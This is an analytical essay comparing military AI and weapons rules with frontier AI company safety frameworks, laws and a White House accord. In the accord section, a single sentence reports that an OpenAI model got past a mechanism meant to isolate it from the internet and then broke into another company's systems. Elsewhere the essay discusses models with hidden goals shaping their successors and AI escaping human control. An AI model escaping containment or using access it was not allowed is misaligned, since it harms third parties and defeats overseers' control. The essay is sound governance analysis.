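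The war in Ukraine is clearly influencing what other governments write, including the British letter of June 2026 on military AI. Methods can also spread through the people who use them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) mentions reports that drug cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. It adds that cartel drone attacks in Mexico had begun to rise before they joined, and that the fighters have so far passed on human skill rather than knowledge of AI.

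In Israel, practice may have changed while the official standard stayed the same. If people approved Lavender's recommendations in twenty seconds each, as reported, the human role had become very small, even though the policy was for the system to assist human analysts. The Israeli military denied the report rather than arguing that twenty seconds was enough, which suggests that the older expectation of a larger human role still had some force. The United States similarly felt obliged to justify its landmines in Korea.

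Governments openly tell other states that a person cannot always approve each shot in air defence, and few states object to the systems themselves. A practice seems most likely to become a norm when governments are willing to defend it in public. By that standard, a reduced human role is well established for shooting down missiles, but not for choosing people to attack. Russian or Israeli conduct could still weaken the expectation of human control over such attacks if other armies copied it and stopped denying it.

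### What the famous successes leave out

People who think internal rules can become international norms cite the Lieber Code and the debris guidelines, which are well known because they spread. The Pentagon has hundreds of directives and instructions, and historians have not studied most of those that foreign ministries ignored. Without knowing how many were ignored, nobody can calculate how often an internal rule succeeds abroad.

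American power alone cannot explain why some norms spread and others did not, because the United States was far stronger when it promoted the drone declaration, which failed, than when it issued the Lieber Code, which succeeded. Early American action was not enough either, because legal reviews of weapons have spread only slowly since 1974. The participation of the critical states looks more important, although three cases are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences among them.

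Hindsight also makes success look quicker and more certain than it was. An observer in 1875, seeing only an unratified draft and a couple of foreign armies using Lieber's rules, might reasonably have called the code a modest failure. The 2023 Declaration on military AI is only three years old, so it may be too early to judge. The drone declaration has had ten years, and in that time the main drone exporters have become less dependent on American approval.

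In a fairer study, researchers would choose cases before knowing how they turned out. They could list every weapons policy the Pentagon issued in one decade, look for foreign versions of each, and judge them all by the same tests of wording, documented links, named approvers, conduct and survival. They would also need to record which parts spread, since the Lieber Code's ban on torture spread abroad, but so did its permission to starve civilians.

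## What the record implies for governing frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also write rules for their own staff. A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on what safeguards, and whose approval, particular model capabilities require. Like a directive, it binds only the people who work for its author, and the author can rewrite it. These frameworks have nevertheless spread faster than Directive 3000.09. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and two years later California passed a law that requires large developers to have one.

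### From a company policy to a statute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had meant to give other companies an example to draw on, and Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that AI risk governance should be "exportable".

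OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies may have copied Anthropic, but they had other reasons to write such a document. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, was promoting the same kind of policy across the industry in September 2023. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November.

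Governments soon asked companies to commit to the practice. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, but those that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

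The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It calls for the makers of the most capable models to produce a similar framework and to report on each model before releasing it. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. These requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model above a set amount of computing power.

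| | Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Anthropic | Companies that signed | Signatories with the most capable models | All large frontier developers |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, within the code's criteria | The company |
| Duty to stop | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No development or deployment above the company's own limit | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | None |
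| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The claim is convincing for California, which built its law around the frameworks. It is weaker for the AI Act, because EU negotiators had largely settled that law by December 2023, when only Anthropic had a full framework in force. The EU code, written later, is a better example of Europe borrowing from company frameworks.

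SB 53 could take effect quickly because the leading companies already had the document it required. Legal review of weapons spread much more slowly, since most of the ministries that accepted the duty had no procedure for it. But California enacted the least demanding part of Anthropic's policy, requiring a framework without requiring a pause. A company must follow its framework, so one that promises little has few legal commitments to keep. It may also amend the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

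In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that seeks to discourage state AI laws and tells White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, but Congress could override it with a federal law.

### How the company policies have changed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the policy's ninth version in less than three years. The Pentagon, by comparison, has reissued Directive 3000.09 once since 2012. In the largest change, made in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and put the more demanding standards among the recommendations. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one developer paused while others carried on,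 the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic has narrowed its original promise to pause. It will delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made allowances for competitors in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. The three companies have thus converged on exceptions for competition as well as on safeguards.

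Anthropic has also amended its rules shortly before applying them. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the change was a sound correction or just convenient for the company.

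A second amendment concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, which made the threshold harder to reach. Even so, on 10 November the company stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic had judged, in a report dated a day earlier, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

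*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The timing suggests that the threshold mattered, but reaching it does not automatically trigger a pause under version 3.4 of the company's policy, which was still listed as the latest version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The pause therefore seems to be a decision by the company's leaders that goes beyond the written policy, and they could end it without amending that policy.

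### Anthropic's policy and the directive, gate by gate

| | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A non-exempt autonomous weapon nears formal development, and later fielding | Every three to six months, and sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| Evidence | A checklist of design, testing, training and law | A Risk Report on capabilities, safeguards, remaining risks and benefits |
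| Named approver | Three senior officials at each stage | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Exceptions | The Deputy Secretary can waive review for urgent military need | No waiver, but the company can cite competitors' models if its board and trust approve |
| Publication | The rule is public, the decisions are not | The rule is public, and so are the reports, with redactions |
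| Who can change it | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The board, after consulting the trust |

The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the company's directors.

The Pentagon's reviewers consider one type of weapon at a time, and that type cannot proceed without their approval. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, so the chief executive may be approving a report on models that customers already use. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Pentagon's requirement is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", but the policy does not specify which decisions are relevant.

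Suppose Anthropic finishes a model two months after its last report, and tests suggest it could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish an analysis of its risks on release. Its own plan also requires it to keep filters that block dangerous answers, check users who ask for exemptions, and guard the model against theft. If those safeguards looked weak but a rival already sold an equally dangerous model, Anthropic could argue that its release would add little risk. The board and the trust would then have to approve the Risk Report. By contrast, the Pentagon's reviewers cannot approve an unreliable weapon just because Russia already has one, although the Deputy Secretary might cite an urgent military need and waive the review.

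Neither set of approvers is independent. The three Pentagon officials come from different offices but all serve the same Secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety. The company must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. It is unclear whether any current model counts as "highly capable" after the November filing, because a model must cross the research threshold to count, and Anthropic based its finding on future models.

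Anthropic publishes much more about its own checks than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out a chain of claims about how likely its models are to have harmful hidden goals and lists ways those claims could be wrong, so critics can challenge each one. Anthropic has also admitted breaking its own rules. In the policy's first year, it completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It responded in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about its senior reviews.

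### Government control without a licensing law

The US government has procedures for frontier models, most of which Congress has not written into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if their makers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

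In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. As Just Security pointed out, the order does not require a licence, and the president could not have imposed one without a statute allowing it.

Within days the administration found another way to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable. But Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality, and did not restore them until 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI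 confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same argument from the left. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve.

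The description seems fair for June, when one company lost access to its own market and another limited a release to avoid trouble. The system's current requirements are harder to determine because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Other governments can read Directive 3000.09, but they cannot copy an American testing procedure whose text is secret, and companies cannot plan to meet it. Any influence the procedure has abroad will probably come from the example the United States sets, and so far it has used export law to stop a release it disliked.

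### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the audits (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

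The document is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". It mostly restates what several of the companies already did, as the Lieber Code restated the customs of war. That made it easy to sign, but it also means that signing shows little about whether the controls work. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet, then broken into another company's systems.

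The accord became more concrete on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and announced dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives these:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a process for controls that monitor whether its models reach into systems unexpectedly.
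- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for its controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, which is more than the Political Declaration on military AI offered. But the announced steps do not specify who counts as an independent auditor, whether the public will see an auditor's findings, or what happens if an auditor finds that a control has failed. The accord also has no equivalent of the directive's two gates. No one has to approve a model before release, so a company could release one even after a damning audit.

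### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A handful of companies build frontier models, and they watch one another closely, so a rule can spread to most of them without a long campaign. They also compete for the same engineers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this competition. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and defence ministries have nothing quite like it. Current employees can also press for rules, as they did at Google, which promised in 2018 not to build weapons after its employees protested.

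Google dropped that promise in 2025, when rivals were winning military work. On military use, competition for customers, which can lower standards, has had more influence than competition for staff, which can raise them. All six signatories of the accord are American, and developers outside the group may matter as much as those inside it. Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers, much as American limits on drone exports helped create a market for Turkish drones.

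AI models are also harder to approve permanently. An air-to-air missile that passes review will be much the same a year later, but a company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it run longer without supervision. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. Regular reports therefore suit AI models better than a single review before release, provided that somebody can withdraw a model when a report shows a problem. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall it because anyone may have a copy, so the only effective review is one before release.

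Outsiders can test a released model, as radar operators can track a dead satellite, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally. This gap has grown more serious as companies use unreleased models for their own research, because a model with harmful goals might influence how engineers build its successor. Amodei wants companies to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

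The Pentagon can also put its rules into weapons contracts because it is usually a weapon's main customer, but no customer has that power over frontier AI. When the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic, it tried to remove limits on Claude.

Congress has also tried to use purchasing to improve safety. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set security standards for contractors that develop or host AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). If those standards protect a company's main development systems, its other customers benefit too. The act also requires a common method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, but the method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028. This requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems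 may have fewer.

### Internal rules first, or law first

Supporters of starting with internal rules can point to how little anyone knew in 2023. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need those safeguards, and it required further tests instead. If Congress had enacted the 2023 threshold, removing it would have taken another statute. Internal rules also give legislators tested provisions to copy, as happened with SB 53.

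But a company can loosen a rule when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic did this with its promise to pause, and its explanation is the best argument against relying on companies. A careful developer cannot keep the whole industry safe, and it may fall behind if it tries. Amodei now accepts much of this. In his November essay, he proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development.

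One argument for binding law is that an AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. Congress reformed American banking after the 2008 crash, and the economy recovered, but people might not recover from an AI system that escaped human control. A law would also bind companies that made no voluntary commitments, and it would remain in force after a change of chief executive.

But a law passed early may be wrong, and the officials who enforce it may lack the expertise to notice. Khan criticized the administration for having hired nobody to prepare for the events of June. A national law also would not bind developers abroad. And a statute does not guarantee strict rules, since the federal law with which the White House wants to override SB 53 might be weaker.

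These objections apply mainly to laws that set technical thresholds. Legislators can instead set the procedure and let the thresholds change, which is roughly what the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed for Directive 3000.09. For frontier AI, such a law could require a named person to approve each major release, an outside reviewer to see the full evidence, and the company to publish the decision. It could also delay any change by a company that loosens a safeguard, which would address the weakness SB 53 left in place. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice of such a change in May 2025, it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the older security rule or wait until July.
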